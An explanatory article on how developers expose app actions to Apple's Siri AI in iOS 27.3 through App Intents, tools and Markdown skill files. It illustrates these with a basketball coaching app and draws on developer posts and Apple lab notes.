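# App skills for Siri AI in iOS 27.3 and macOS 27.3

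## What are app skills, and what are they built on?

An app skill is a text file inside an app that gives Siri AI, Apple's assistant, instructions for combining the app's actions to handle a complex request. The app's developer writes it in ordinary language, using Markdown, a plain-text format with simple marks for headings and lists. The actions are pieces of the app's code, and the skill only describes when to use each one.

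A basketball coaching app might store teams, players, drills and practice plans. After training, a coach says, "Add a note to the press break drill that Maya should pass sooner." (A press break is a rehearsed way of getting the ball past defenders who guard the whole court.) The app may hold that drill in both the coach's library, for use all season, and the plan for that evening's practice. Because the note is about one player on one evening, it probably belongs in the practice plan, and it should be added to the notes already there instead of replacing them. A language model can't work out either of these things from an action called "edit notes" alone, but a few sentences in a skill can explain both.

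*Finally, Apple Frees us from Domains* (Morgan, 2026) includes a similar skill that Morgan drafted for Elite Hoops, his coaching app, the day after Apple announced the feature. The draft has a rule for telling a reusable drill from its copy in a practice, and another for adding to notes unless the coach asks to replace them. Apple's developer guide, quoted in *Siri AI's Evolution Is Both Surprising and Obvious* (Viticci, 2026), suggests much the same kind of content: which action suits which step, what order to run them in, how to tell similar actions or items apart, and what not to do.

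Many requests with several steps don't need a skill. Apple engineers said in an online question session on 5 November 2026 that Siri AI can chain actions without one, according to Gubarenko's (2026) write-up, *Apple Intelligence Group Lab 11/5/26*. They recommended skills for knowledge of the app's subject and for sequences that vary between requests. They also stressed that a skill guides the model but does not guarantee the order of its actions.

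### How a language model acts through software

A language model produces text. To let it act, programmers surround it with software that turns some of that text into commands. The usual name for this is tool calling, a "tool" being any action on offer to the model. It works as a loop:

1. The software gives the model the user's request and a list of tools. Each tool has a name, a description in plain words and a set of parameters, which are blanks to fill in, such as a player's name or shirt number.
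2. The model picks a tool and writes out a call, consisting of the tool's name and a value for each parameter.
3. The software runs the matching code and adds the result to the text that the model has to work from.
4. The model reads the result and either writes another call or answers the user.

The model chooses a tool by its name and description, without access to the code behind it, so a vague description can lead to the wrong choice even when the code works. According to the Apple engineers, clear titles and descriptions for parameters help Siri AI work out which values and units the speaker means.

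Morgan's main example shows how the loop works. A coach asks Siri AI to add Maya to the Tigers in Elite Hoops, says that she is a point guard with number 12, and then asks it to open that team. Siri AI first has to match the name "the Tigers" to a team stored in the app, because the app can only add Maya to a specific stored team. Next it fills in the new player's team, name, position and number, and adds her. Finally, it uses the search result again to identify "that team" and opens it.

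Siri AI can also use earlier results in later requests. Morgan imagines the coach asking for all the press break plays, then telling Siri AI to email "those play notes" to a colleague, without listing the plays again or repeating the app's name. He says Apple designed the new system to handle all this, but his post doesn't report testing it.

The method is not unique to Apple. Voorhees (2026), in *Notes from Apple’s Siri AI Labs*, compares Siri AI's use of tools to the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a published standard that lets other software offer tools to AI systems, including the coding agents Codex and Claude Code. Apple's version differs mainly in where the tools come from. Many apps already had descriptions of their actions for other purposes, and Apple let developers offer those to the model. The developer Anders Borum called this "the obvious (if hard) thing" in a post that Tsai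 (2026) collected in *Siri AI Open to “All” Developers*.

### App Intents and the Spotlight index

The existing descriptions belong to App Intents, the programming framework from Apple that apps use to describe their actions and content to the rest of the system. It was introduced in iOS 16 and macOS 13, several versions before Siri AI. The Shortcuts app, Spotlight search, widgets and the Action button on an iPhone use the same descriptions, according to Apple's reference page for the framework, *App Intents*. Cassinelli writes in *App Intents Is The Engine Behind Some of the Most Delightful Experiences* that he has always struggled to explain the framework to potential clients because it covers much more than Shortcuts.

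An app intent (singular, lowercase) is one action an app can perform, described in code with a name, a description and parameters. In the imaginary coaching app, "add a player" is an app intent, and its parameters are the team and the player's name, position and number.

An app entity is a kind of content that the system can find and refer to. In the coaching app, "Team" is an app entity, and the Tigers are one instance of it. According to Apple's summary of a session at its June 2026 developer conference, developers describe an entity by specifying what it is, how to identify it and which of its properties matter. For a team, the properties might include its name and age group. Developers can also define app enums, which are fixed lists of values, such as a list of the five playing positions.

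When a developer builds the app, the compiler (the program that turns source code into a finished app) also generates the information that Siri AI and other parts of the system need to find these intents and entities. The coach does not have to set anything up by hand.

Siri AI uses the on-device Spotlight semantic index to find content by meaning as well as by matching words. Spotlight is Apple's device-wide search feature, and an app can add its entities to the index. A coach who asks for "the play against full-court pressure" could then get the one saved as "Press break", although the two phrases have hardly a word in common. Semantic indexes usually do this by converting each piece of text into a long list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The search then looks for the lists closest to the one for the request.

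WWDCNotes' *Build intelligent Siri experiences with App Schemas*, a volunteer's notes on the same June session, recommends the index for collections of a reasonable size. For very large collections, or ones stored on a server, the app can take the user's words and run the search itself. The developer then has full control over the matching but loses the search by meaning. An app with millions of products would probably run its own search, while a coach's two hundred drills fit easily in the index.

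Intents and entities also help Siri AI handle requests about what is on the screen. A developer can link each visible item to its entity, so that "move this player to the Tigers" refers to the player whose page is open. Apps can also pass entities to one another, which Apple's example of a complex request depends on. When someone asks Siri AI to send their favorite sneakers to their partner in a messaging app, Siri AI finds the sneakers among the favorites in a shopping app, works out who the partner is, finds that person in Contacts and sends the details through the messaging app.

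### From June to November 2026

Apple (2026) announced Siri AI in a press release on 8 June 2026 as an entirely new version of Siri, and opened it to developers for testing the same day. It runs on Apple's own language models, some on the device and some on Private Cloud Compute, Apple's servers for AI requests that a device does not process itself. Apple trained those models with the help of Google's Gemini models, according to Engadget's *iOS 27 with Siri AI will be available on September 14* (2026). A component Apple calls the system orchestrator connects the assistant to the Spotlight index and to an "App Toolbox", which both work entirely on the device.

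At that stage, developers could connect an app to Siri AI's new abilities only where its actions or content fitted descriptions, called schemas, that Apple had written in advance. At a question session during the June conference, someone asked why Apple had chosen hard-coded schemas when Markdown skills, as in GPT or Claude, might be more flexible. Apple lists the question in its index to the recording.

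The public release came with iOS 27, which Apple scheduled for 14 September. Siri AI was still labelled a beta when it shipped, according to the title of a September post by Tsai.

On 3 November Apple released the first betas of iOS, iPadOS, macOS and visionOS 27.3, along with the Siri AI Developer Preview, an early-access programme for developers to build and test the new connections. Hardy (2026) reported the opening that day in *Siri AI opens to third-party apps in iOS 27.3 beta*. The timing surprised Viticci, who called it a major reversal for an update in the middle of a yearly cycle, and Greg Pierce, another of the developers in Tsai's collection, who had not expected anything like it before the next summer conference.

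Apple's announcement, which both Tsai and Viticci quote at length, made three changes:

- Any app can bring its own actions to Siri AI through App Intents, whatever its subject. People ask in their own words, and Siri AI carries out the action that the developer has built. Apple's examples were checking a delivery, booking a reservation and placing an order.
- Developers can add skills, for complex requests that combine several actions.
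- Siri AI can bring up any entity in the Spotlight semantic index. Until then an entity had to fit one of Apple's ready-made descriptions.

The second change depends on the first, because a skill for the coaching app would have had few actions to combine before Siri AI could freely call "add a player" or "edit notes".

Apple said it had also begun rolling out the new capabilities in fifteen of its own apps, including Calendar, Mail, Finder and Weather, so that a user could find a coffee shop they visited last week or archive files that nobody had opened in over a year. Viticci found three skills by Apple in the first beta, including one for selecting and editing text in Notes. Other companies can use the preview to build and test tools and skills for their apps, but they cannot release them on the App Store until the spring of 2027.

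### Where the information comes from

Apple's announcement and documentation are the best sources for what the system should do and what Apple supports, but they are weaker evidence of how well it works. The delivery, reservation and sneaker examples describe intended behaviour, and companies introducing a product choose examples that make it look good.

Apple engineers gave more practical detail in two online labs, where they answered developers' questions. What is known about the labs comes mostly from Voorhees, who attended one, and Gubarenko, who condensed the answers of 5 November and warns that some inaccuracies may remain. The two accounts agree on the figures that both report, which suggests that the notes are accurate but doesn't independently confirm Apple's claims, because both men heard the same engineers. The engineers sometimes had no answer. For example, when asked whether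 usage limits for Siri AI apply to the developer or to the user, they sent the questioner to Apple's forums.

Viticci's other evidence comes from the beta firmware, the system software that Apple sends to testers. He extracted names such as `view_skill`, which he explains as the command that loads one skill's instructions. Names like this are good evidence that a mechanism exists in the beta, though Apple can rename or remove any of them before release. His explanations of what they do are partly interpretation. The skills he found in the firmware are stronger evidence, because anyone can read their instructions in full.

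Developers' posts are useful for learning what the work involves and what is missing. Borum, for instance, wants a way to offer an action to Siri AI alone and keep it out of Shortcuts. But most of these posts date from the first days of the preview, and the developers' enthusiasm is largely for a design they had long wanted. The posts contain little information about how often Siri AI gets a request right.

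### Three routes into Siri AI

Voorhees's lab notes list three ways to connect an app to Siri AI, not counting the older App Shortcuts, which depend on set phrases containing the app's name.

- A schema is a description that Apple has written for a common action or kind of content, such as sending a message, and that an app's own intent or entity can adopt.
- A tool is an app intent that the developer has marked as one Siri AI may choose and call in response to a free-form request.
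- A skill is a Markdown file of instructions on when and how to combine the app's tools.

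## Why could Siri AI work with only some kinds of app before version 27.3?

Before version 27.3, Siri AI could act on a freely worded request only if a schema covered its subject. Apple had written schemas for common subjects such as messages, mail and photos, but none for coaching basketball. A coach could still add a player by voice, but only through an App Shortcut.

### How a schema works

1. Apple chooses a subject area, which it calls a domain, such as messages.
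2. It decides which actions and kinds of content belong to that domain and writes a schema for each. The messages domain has schemas for sending a message, for drafting one and for the message itself.
3. It trains Siri's language model on the schemas and supplies sample phrases for them. Apple engineers described this step at a question session in June 2026, which Apple published as *Apple Intelligence Group Lab* (2026).
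4. A developer labels a matching intent or entity in an app with the schema's name and connects the schema's parameters to the app's own code.

In Apple's June session on schemas, Apple engineer Dan Niemeyer demonstrated the last step with UnicornChat, a sample app for chatting with fictional unicorns. He adopted the `sendMessage` schema. The code copied out by WWDCNotes shows that it has eight parameters: the text, the destination, a subject line, attached files, an audio recording, places, links and a time to send the message later. Only the destination always needs a value, since a message might contain only a photo or a link.

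Niemeyer then asked Siri to send a unicorn called Glow a question about movies. Siri found Glow among the app's contacts, filled in the destination and the text, and ran the app's code without opening the app. He had written no code to interpret the sentence, because Apple had already defined for Siri what sending a message involves.

Some schemas only work together. When Niemeyer tried to build UnicornChat with `sendMessage` alone, the build failed with an error in Xcode, Apple's program for making apps. Siri may need to show a draft for approval before it sends a message, so the app also had to adopt `draftMessage`. Xcode offered to generate an outline of the missing code.

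### Choosing between apps with the same schema

Any messaging app can adopt `sendMessage`, and many people have several messaging apps. The surest way to get the right one is to name it in the request. An Apple engineer wrote in *App Name tied to Siri action*, a thread on Apple's developer forum, that people might need to do this at first, but that the system would learn over time which app they use for each action.

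The system already has information about actions that people start through Siri or the Shortcuts app. It can't learn from what they do by tapping inside an app unless the app reports it, and Apple calls such a report a donation. Antonio Cancio, another Apple engineer, explained the process in *Explore advanced App Intents features for Siri and Apple Intelligence* (2026). When someone sends a message by hand in UnicornChat, the app creates the same intent that Siri would have used, fills in the recipient and the text, and donates it. The system keeps the donation in a temporary transcript. If the person often messages Glow in UnicornChat, a later request to message Glow may go to that app even if they don't name it.

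In *Donations and discovery*, Apple asks developers to donate only the actions people take in the app's own interface. Cancio added that the system may ignore an app that donates excessively, which should make it harder for an app to get chosen for requests by filling the transcript with donations.

Apple's engineers differed on how firmly this determines which app Siri uses. One said at the June lab that Siri wouldn't even try Apple's Messages app for a colleague the user always contacts through another app. Cancio said only that Siri "might infer the right app".

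Siri also uses donations to identify what is already under way. If a driver starts navigation by hand and later asks Siri to add a stop, the donation lets Siri work out which route the driver means.

### Which apps had a domain

*App schema domains*, a page of Apple's documentation, lists thirteen domains that work with Siri: audio, calendar, camera, clock, files, mail, maps, messages, notes, phone, photos, reminders and a general one called system. The first twelve correspond closely to Apple's own apps.

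Eight more domains work only in the Shortcuts app: books, browsers, journals, presentations, document readers, spreadsheets, whiteboards and word processors. A journaling app could therefore adopt a schema designed for journals and still not work with Siri AI, as an Apple engineer confirmed in the forum thread *Shortcut-specific domains?*. The distinction was easy to miss. At the June lab, an engineer used a request for a book by a certain author to illustrate how Siri AI finds content, although the books domain works only in Shortcuts.

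Any app that lets people search or open its content can use the system domain, but the domain covers little else. One engineer gave the example of asking Siri to order a bicycle from a marketplace app. Siri would open the app's own search, and the customer would continue by hand. Similarly, Siri could have searched a coaching app for "press break", but it couldn't have added the note about Maya's passing.

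Some developers tried to fit their content into a schema meant for something else. In Apple's *App Intents & Siri Q&A* (2026), a forum event, one developer asked whether tasks linked to a person could be treated as reminders. The reminder schema required each reminder to belong to a list, so the developer would have had to supply one somehow. Another wanted Siri to copy an image from the screen into an app and tried the schema for adding pictures to a photo album. Siri repeatedly answered that it couldn't add things to that app.

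### App Shortcuts and their fixed phrases

An app can have at most ten App Shortcuts, and developers write the phrases for each one in advance, according to WWDC Notes on a 2022 Apple session. The notes also advise developers to think of natural variations on each phrase in every language the app supports.

Morgan already had an App Shortcut in Elite Hoops. A coach could ask Siri to "add a player to a team in Elite Hoops", and Siri would then ask for the team, name, position and jersey number. But "Maya's joining the Tigers, she's number 12" would not have worked, because it doesn't name the app or resemble the stored phrase. An App Shortcut works by matching phrases, not by interpreting the request.

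Even when Siri recognised a phrase, it could fail to use a detail the speaker had included. Another developer at the forum event had written phrases that combined a Manhattan avenue with a street number, and had listed alternatives such as "forty third" for the numbers. Siri recognised the phrases well, but then asked which number the speaker wanted instead of using the one it had just heard.

In *Does Siri AI work with app Intents that don't fit any Schemas?*, a member of Apple's developer relations team wrote that in iOS 27 Siri could recognise phrases similar to those stored in an App Shortcut. A developer replied that phrases still had to be exact at the time. Neither posted test results. Looser matching would have helped with small changes of wording, but it wouldn't have provided the built-in understanding of the action that comes with a schema.

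The limit of ten was a problem for larger apps. In *Adopting AppIntents and AppEntities for Apple Intelligence*, a developer with more than ten intents asked for advice, and an Apple engineer still recommended App Shortcuts as the best option for actions outside the domains. Another developer in the thread wanted people to be able to say "set the bass on the bedroom speaker to 4" and called the lack of a suitable schema a serious limitation.

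### What Apple told developers in June 2026

Many developers couldn't tell at first whether their apps would work with Siri AI. In *Confused about App Intents integration in iOS27*, a developer called zulfishah described an app with contacts and tags, which had separate intents for creating a tag and for adding tags to a contact. These worked as ordinary app intents but matched none of Apple's schemas. After watching the June session, zulfishah asked whether the intents would work with the new Siri and complained that the videos didn't explain what was possible.

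Apple's documentation didn't make clear whether Siri AI could use intents that don't support a schema. Another developer in the thread pointed to a page that described Siri AI as working "better" with intents that support one, which suggests that other intents work too. A second page didn't mention custom intents.

A developer called quasistoic read the rules as strict and gave an example of what they excluded. One of Apple's sample apps teaches developers to describe hiking trails as app entities, but no domain covers trails, so a hiker couldn't ask Siri AI to compare two routes. Similarly, in *Siri AI’s onscreen awareness can’t understand an AppEntity without a schema?*, the developer of a real hiking and cycling app wanted people to be able to ask how far they still had to go. Quasistoic suggested letting developers define their own domains, or letting the on-device model infer a domain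 from a well-described entity.

In the thread *Questions for App Intents & Siri Q&A*, svoest asked about apps outside the domains. An Apple engineer replied that Siri AI could only invoke intents that followed a supported schema. Developers couldn't write their own schemas. The engineer later added that App Shortcuts and in-app search were still available.

It was less clear whether Siri AI could at least find content that had no schema. The engineer who answered svoest said it couldn't, but quasistoic had understood from Apple's engineers at the forum event that it could. Apple's November announcement fits the first answer better, because it presented access to any entity in the Spotlight index as new.

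Quasistoic also suggested working around the restriction by building a separate AI agent into the app. Siri would use the messages schema to pass requests to the agent as if it were a person. This would have required a second assistant just to let Siri reach the app's actions, and nobody in the thread reported trying it.

At the June lab, the engineers answered a question from the thread about apps that match no domain by advising developers to adopt whichever parts of the schemas fitted. Zulfishah asked there about describing contacts with the schema for a person in a messaging app, and the engineers said this was acceptable, but it did not help with tags. Quasistoic wrote afterwards that the only positive thing about the lab was one engineer's empathy.

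### Apple's reasons and Morgan's objection

Later in the same lab, at 45:38 in the recording, the engineers answered the question of why Apple had hard-coded its schemas instead of using Markdown skills. They gave several reasons:

- People who learn to use Siri with one messaging app can use it the same way with another.
- Siri can ask for confirmation before a risky action, such as sending money. It can also treat shared content differently, for instance by deleting a private calendar event straight away but checking first if other people are invited.
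- Apple can train Siri on the same actions in many languages, so developers don't have to write phrases for each one.
- Schemas help keep the assistant private to the person using it.

The first three follow from how schemas work. If Apple has defined an action as deleting a calendar event, Siri can identify it as destructive in advance, whatever the developer calls it. As another example, the engineer who answered svoest said that schemas help the system determine when someone must unlock the device before an action runs.

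The privacy argument is weaker, because the engineers didn't explain what a fixed list of actions adds to privacy. They had said earlier in the session that content in the Spotlight index is available only to the system, but that protection comes from the index. The example of sending money was also awkward. Apple had no finance domain, as another participant had already pointed out, so a banking app couldn't get the protection through a schema of its own.

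In its written summary of the answer, Apple says it chose schemas deliberately, as a tradeoff for consistency and privacy, and that an open system of described skills would make it harder to ensure a predictable and safe experience. The engineers promised in June only to keep making things better. Five months later, Apple announced an open system of this kind and kept the schemas alongside it.

Morgan argued that apps were too varied for any set of schemas fixed in advance to cover them. "Apps do not fit into pretty little boxes," he wrote after the November announcement. Apple could have added a basketball domain, but that would not have helped the hiking app or the bedroom speaker.

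In an earlier post, *iOS 27, Your App, and Siri*, he had told developers to use a schema whenever they could, because Apple had already trained Siri on schemas, and had wondered what was left for those who couldn't. According to Voorhees, Apple's engineers said at the November lab that schemas were still the best way to get Siri to respond, since Apple had done the work to make sure they function. Voorhees's notes include no success rates to support Apple's judgement, but it is plausible for a common action such as sending a message. For "add a player", which had no schema, version 27.3 let the developer offer the app's own intent to Siri AI as a tool.

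## How does an app's action become a tool that Siri can call?

A developer turns an app intent into a tool by adding a marker to its code. Many apps already have suitable intents that their developers wrote for Shortcuts or an App Shortcut. These intents may need better titles and descriptions, because Siri AI's language model will use them to choose which tool to call.

### Writing and marking an app intent

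Developers write app intents in Swift, Apple's programming language. In the imaginary coaching app, the intent for adding a player might look like this:

```swift
struct AddPlayer: AppIntent {
    static let title: LocalizedStringResource = "Add Player"
    static let description = IntentDescription(
        "Adds a new player to a team. Does not move existing players.")

    @Parameter(title: "Team")
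    var team: TeamEntity

    @Parameter(title: "Player's name")
    var name: String

    @Parameter(title: "Position")
    var position: Position?

    @Parameter(title: "Jersey number")
    var number: Int?

    func perform() async throws -> some IntentResult {
        try await Roster.shared.add(name, to: team,
                                    position: position, number: number)
        return .result()
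    }
}
```

Each `@Parameter` line sets up one blank. The team has to be a `TeamEntity`, a team already stored in the app, and the position has to come from a fixed list. The name can be any text. The question marks make the position and the number optional, so a coach can add a player who doesn't have a shirt number yet. The code under `perform()` adds the player, and if it fails, it reports an error to the system.

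In a June 2026 guide to App Intents, the software firm 3nsofts told developers to write titles and descriptions with users in mind, since Siri and Shortcuts display them. When an action is a tool, the language model reads them too. "Add Player" is a good label for a person looking at a list of actions, but the model may also have to choose between this action and one that moves a player to another team. The description in the example therefore rules out using the action for such moves.

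The last step is to add the marker, which Morgan calls "the new macro". A macro is a short label in the code that the compiler expands into more code. Schemas already use macros. In an example from Apple, the line `@AppIntent(schema: .audio.addToPlaylist)` marks an intent as performing the add-to-playlist action from the audio domain. Apple doesn't define what a custom tool does, so Siri AI depends on the developer's description of the action.

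According to Gubarenko, Apple's engineers described the marking as a small code change. They pointed developers to a Siri Integration Advisor and the coding-agent skills in Xcode. Voorhees explains that these skills help developers add Siri support to an app and test it. The coding-agent skills are instructions for an AI agent that helps write the app, whereas an app skill goes inside the finished app for Siri AI to read.

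### Why existing intents have to opt in

Apple does not offer existing app intents to Siri AI automatically. Even an App Shortcut, which Siri could already run, needs the new marker. When someone asked about this at the lab on 5 November, the engineers said that choosing a tool from a request in the user's own words is a different problem from matching a set phrase.

The developer of an App Shortcut chooses in advance which phrases will start the action and can test them all, whereas a request that calls a tool could be worded in almost any way. "Add a player to the Tigers" would probably work without any preparation, because it is close to the intent's title. "Maya made the team, put her down as a Tiger" is harder, since it contains neither "add" nor "player". The engineers warned that automatically offered intents handle obvious requests but fail on unusual ones.

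Requiring a marker is supposed to encourage developers to evaluate an action before releasing it. Gubarenko describes this only as encouragement, so a developer could presumably add the marker without running the tests.

Users gain nothing from the new system in an app whose developer hasn't marked any intents. Viticci writes that Siri AI now works with any kind of app, but that developers first have to modernize their intents and integrate them with Siri.

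### The limit of 40 tools

An app can offer at most 40 tools. The engineers gave this figure when someone asked whether exposing more intents makes Siri worse at choosing the right one. Gubarenko's notes contain no accuracy figures for different numbers of tools, so it isn't clear whether Siri gets less accurate well before 40.

The engineers recommended offering only the tools that people need for meaningful actions. Each tool should do one thing, such as searching for a product or adding it to a cart. They told developers to use Siri Evaluations, Apple's test system, to check whether the tools' number, organization, descriptions and parameters lead to reliable choices, and to expect several rounds of changes.

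Forty tools is a lot more than the ten App Shortcuts an app can have, but a large app could still run out. Suppose the coaching app stores teams, players, drills, plays and practice plans. Tools to open, create, edit and delete each of these would use 20. The engineers said that the current design generally requires a separate "open" intent for each kind of entity, so the app can't easily use one tool to open everything. They weren't sure whether Apple's ready-made `system.open` schema could get around this and suggested that the developer who had asked try it.

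The developer would probably do better to leave out actions that coaches rarely need by voice, such as deleting a whole team, than to merge the five editing tools into one. A merged tool would need a vaguer description and an extra parameter for the kind of item, which the model would have to fill in correctly.

### When an app's tools are visible to Siri

Siri AI doesn't consider every tool on the device for every request. Someone with 50 apps that each offered 40 tools would have 2,000 of them, and many would have similar descriptions. A custom tool is available only when the context points to its app. Gubarenko lists four such situations, as examples:

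- The person names the app.
- The app is on screen.
- The app has an active Live Activity, which is a display that an app keeps up to date on the Lock Screen and elsewhere while something is in progress.
- A search has returned one of the app's entities.

Benjamin Mayo of 9to5Mac, quoted by Tsai, gives the example of a passenger who has ordered a car through a ride-sharing app, which is running a Live Activity for the trip. If the passenger says "change the ride address", Siri AI matches the request to that app, even though the passenger hasn't named it.

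The on-screen rule works together with the labels that developers attach to visible content. Apple said in June, before custom tools existed, that these labels help Siri determine which actions apply to what someone is looking at. A coach with Maya's page open could say "change her number to 14", and Siri AI would be able to identify both the player and the app.

The same coach might run into trouble saying "Put Maya down as a point guard" while reading email, because the request doesn't mention the coaching app and the app isn't on screen. The request could still work if Siri AI first searched for Maya and found her among the app's players, because the search result would make the app's tools available. It isn't clear from Gubarenko's notes whether Siri AI would run a search in this situation.

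With schemas, Siri chooses between apps partly based on the person's history. The engineers said that custom tools are less ambiguous because they depend on context. But the context can point to two apps at once, for example when two delivery apps both have a Live Activity and someone asks where their parcel is. The engineers did not describe a setting that lets users choose a default app for custom tools.

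### Filling in several parameters at once

The developer who wanted to give Siri a Manhattan avenue and a street number in one phrase had run into a limit of App Shortcuts that tools don't have. The engineers said Siri can fill several of a tool's parameters, including free-text ones, from one spoken request.

The wording of a parameter's title matters because it can specify the unit. For example, a drill in the coaching app might have a parameter for its length. If the developer calls it "Duration", the number 15 could mean seconds or minutes. The title "Duration in minutes" removes that ambiguity, so the model can turn "make it a quarter of an hour" into 15.

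Some requests have many details that belong together. The engineers gave the example of a flight search, which might include two airports, two dates and a number of passengers. A developer can define these details as a group, called a "generable" app entity, and reuse it in several tools. Siri creates the entity when a request needs one. It is temporary, unlike the Tigers, which have to exist in the app before anyone can add a player to them.

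### Adding Maya to the Tigers

Morgan's app Elite Hoops already had the two app intents his example needs, one for creating a player and one for opening a team. With the App Shortcut, Siri had to ask for the player's details, and opening the team was a separate action. Morgan could have built a shortcut that did both, but he would have had to connect the steps himself.

With both intents marked as tools, the coach could give all of Maya's details in one request and end with "Then open that team."

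| Words in the request | What Siri AI does with them |
|---|---|
| "in Elite Hoops" | Makes the app's tools available |
| "the Tigers" | Searches for the stored team and uses it as the team parameter |
| "Maya" | Fills in the name |
| "a point guard" | Fills in the position |
| "number 12" | Fills in the jersey number |
| "open that team" | Calls the second tool with the team it has already found |

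The word "add" doesn't correspond to a parameter, but it helps the model choose between the tools.

Morgan had not yet added the marker to his own intents when he wrote this. The request is also quite easy, because the coach names the app, gives every detail, and puts the two actions in the order they have to happen.

Morgan has the coach mention, when asking for the press break plays, that the team is running them that night, because adding Maya to the roster wouldn't have given Siri AI the game plan. Morgan also points out that he could already have built a shortcut to find plays and email them. With Siri AI, nobody has to plan that combination in advance, because it can now put the steps together during the conversation.

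### Chaining actions across apps

Apple's example of sending favorite sneakers to a partner, which Viticci quotes, goes further because it involves a shopping app, Contacts and a messaging app. Apple's description doesn't include a skill, which fits what the engineers said about Siri chaining tools without one. Either developer would also struggle to write instructions for the whole sequence, since the maker of the shopping app can't know which messaging app a customer uses.

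Developers still have to prepare their apps. The shopping app must make the sneakers searchable and supply them in a form that a messaging app can use, such as text, a picture or a link. The term for this form in Morgan's draft skill is "transferable representation". If the shopping app stored its favorites without describing them as entities, Siri AI couldn't find them.

The example may not need any custom tools. Apple has a schema for sending a message, and Siri AI finds the sneakers and the partner by searching. Only finding the sneakers was new in November, because no schema covers shoes and Siri AI could previously find only content that matched a schema. A request to order the sneakers and then tell the partner would need a tool from the shopping app. Siri AI could get access to that tool without the user naming the app, since the search would already have returned something from the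 app.

### Running a tool without opening the app

Siri AI can run a tool without bringing its app to the screen if the tool is visible. For example, a coach who adds a player while reading a message probably wants to stay in the message.

The code can run in an App Intents extension, a smaller program that comes with the app and that the system can start separately. The engineers said that extensions generally start faster than full apps. Developers can also put an intent in a framework, a package of code that the app and its extension share. The system can then use whichever program is already running, or start the extension if neither is. The engineers didn't promise a specific time when asked how long an action would take.

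The time depends on Apple's Private Cloud Compute servers as well as the extension, because tool requests go through those servers. Siri AI therefore needs an internet connection to call any tool, even one whose code runs entirely on the phone.

Tools don't carry over from one device to another. When a developer whose iPhone app remotely controls a Mac app asked where its intents should go, the engineers said that an intent called on the iPhone has no automatic way to run in the Mac app. They recommended writing the intents for both platforms and having the apps handle any communication between them.

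### Comparison with the Model Context Protocol

Voorhees compares Siri AI's tools to MCP, a standard that gives a model much the same information as an app intent does. For example, a programmer who wants a coding agent to look up bug reports can connect it to an MCP server, a program that offers tools for this. The server supplies each tool's name, description and list of inputs.

The programmer usually has to add the MCP server to the agent's settings, while Siri AI's tools come with an app that the person has installed anyway. MCP is an open standard, so the same server can work with agents from different companies. Siri AI's tools are part of Apple's own framework and follow Apple's rules about when they are available to Siri AI.

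Another difference is that developers write MCP tools for AI systems, whereas an app intent can have several uses. In Tsai's collection, Anders Borum says he is very happy with the changes in 27.3 and that one intent often works well both as a Shortcuts action and as a tool. But he would sometimes like to have one intent for Shortcuts and another for Siri AI, and he can't offer an intent to Siri AI alone.

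The coaching app could easily have this problem, though Borum's post doesn't include an example. Someone building a shortcut might want an action that returns every player on a team, to use in later steps. For Siri AI, the developer might prefer a narrower action that finds the players who missed the last practice. If the developer writes both, the narrower action also appears in Shortcuts, where it lengthens the list people have to look through. The developer can keep the broader action from Siri AI by not marking it as a tool.

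## What does a skill file contain, and where does its format come from?

A skill file contains a name, a description and instructions in ordinary language. The format comes from Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, and several coding agents supported it before Apple did.

### The file and its place in the app

Each skill has its own folder with a file named `SKILL.md` inside. To include skills in an app, the developer adds a skills bundle in Xcode, a folder that Apple's software treats as a single item. With two skills, the bundle for the imaginary coaching app would look like this, following the layout that Morgan gives:

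```
Skills.skillsbundle/
└── Skills/
    ├── roster-changes/
    │   └── SKILL.md
    └── practice-notes/
        └── SKILL.md
```

When the developer builds the app, Xcode checks the files and compiles the bundle into it. People get the skills with the app, without a separate install. The developer would presumably have to release an app update to change even one sentence in a skill.

The file for roster changes might read:

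```markdown
---
name: roster-changes
description: Moves players between teams and adds new ones. Use when a
  coach says that someone is joining, leaving or changing teams.
---
1. Search for the player. If the player is already on a team, use the
   move player tool. Use the add player tool only for someone new.
2. Before either step, use the list players tool to check whether the
   team already has that jersey number. If so, ask for another.
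```

Teams in different age groups can have the same name. If the coach
could mean either one, ask which.

Don't delete a player who leaves. Use the archive player tool, so that
the coach keeps the player's records.
```

The part between the two rows of hyphens is the front matter. It is written in YAML, a simple format in which each line has a field name, a colon and a value. Everything below the front matter is instructions.

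Siri AI uses a skill's description to decide whether the skill suits a request, so good instructions don't help if the description is too vague. If the description is "Helps with rosters", Siri AI might not connect the skill to the request "Maya's leaving us". The Agent Skills *Specification*, which defines the format, gives "Helps with PDFs" as an example of a poor description. It recommends stating what the skill does and when to use it, and including words likely to appear in relevant requests.

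### What the instructions should settle

Apple's guide, as Viticci quotes it, says that Siri already knows about an app's intents and entities but may need help choosing among them when a request is complex. The roster skill has an example of each of the guide's four points:

- **Which intent to use for which step.** "Put Maya on the Tigers" could mean adding a new player or moving an existing one. The first instruction tells Siri AI how to find out.
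- **The order of the steps.** If Siri AI checked the jersey numbers after moving Maya, the team might already have two players wearing number 12.
- **How to tell similar intents or entities apart.** The coach may have an under-12 team and an under-14 team that are both called the Tigers.
- **What not to do.** "Take Maya off the team" sounds like a request to delete her, but the coach may want her records next season.

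The instructions refer to "the move player tool", although the developer's code might call it `MovePlayerIntent`. According to Gubarenko, Apple's engineers recommended this kind of plain wording at the lab on 5 November, giving the example of "get car tool" instead of the Swift type's name. They also advised against mangled identifiers, which are names a compiler generates for its own use. For example, the Swift compiler turns a type called `AddPlayer` in a program called Coach into `$s5Coach9AddPlayerV`, which would be hard for a person to check and doesn't help the model.

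The engineers added that tool names, tool descriptions and skill instructions should reinforce one another. If the tool's title is "Archive Player" and the skill refers to "the retirement action", the model has to infer that they are the same. The developer can avoid this by using the same term in both places.

The engineers said a skill can't stop Siri AI from calling a tool directly. So the rule against deleting players is only advice to the model. If the developer never wants Siri AI to delete a player, it would be safer not to mark the delete intent as a tool.

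### Morgan's skill for a coaching library

Morgan's draft for Elite Hoops is called `coaching-library`. It covers finding, reviewing, annotating and sharing plays, drills and practice plans, and its instructions are only about 130 words long. The table paraphrases each instruction and gives a mistake it could prevent.

| Rule in the draft | Mistake it could prevent |
|---|---|
| Start from the coach's goal, even if the coach doesn't name an item or action | A coach asks for "something to beat full-court pressure", and Siri AI looks for a drill with that title |
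| Search the notes and other details as well as the names | Siri AI misses a press break that the coach saved as "Blue" |
| Keep working with items the coach has already settled on | Siri AI searches again for "those plays" and emails different ones |
| Use saved content to review or summarize the library | The model describes a typical press break from its general knowledge instead of the coach's own version |
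| Record feedback with the action for editing coaching notes | Siri AI creates a new drill, or puts the comment in Apple's Notes app |
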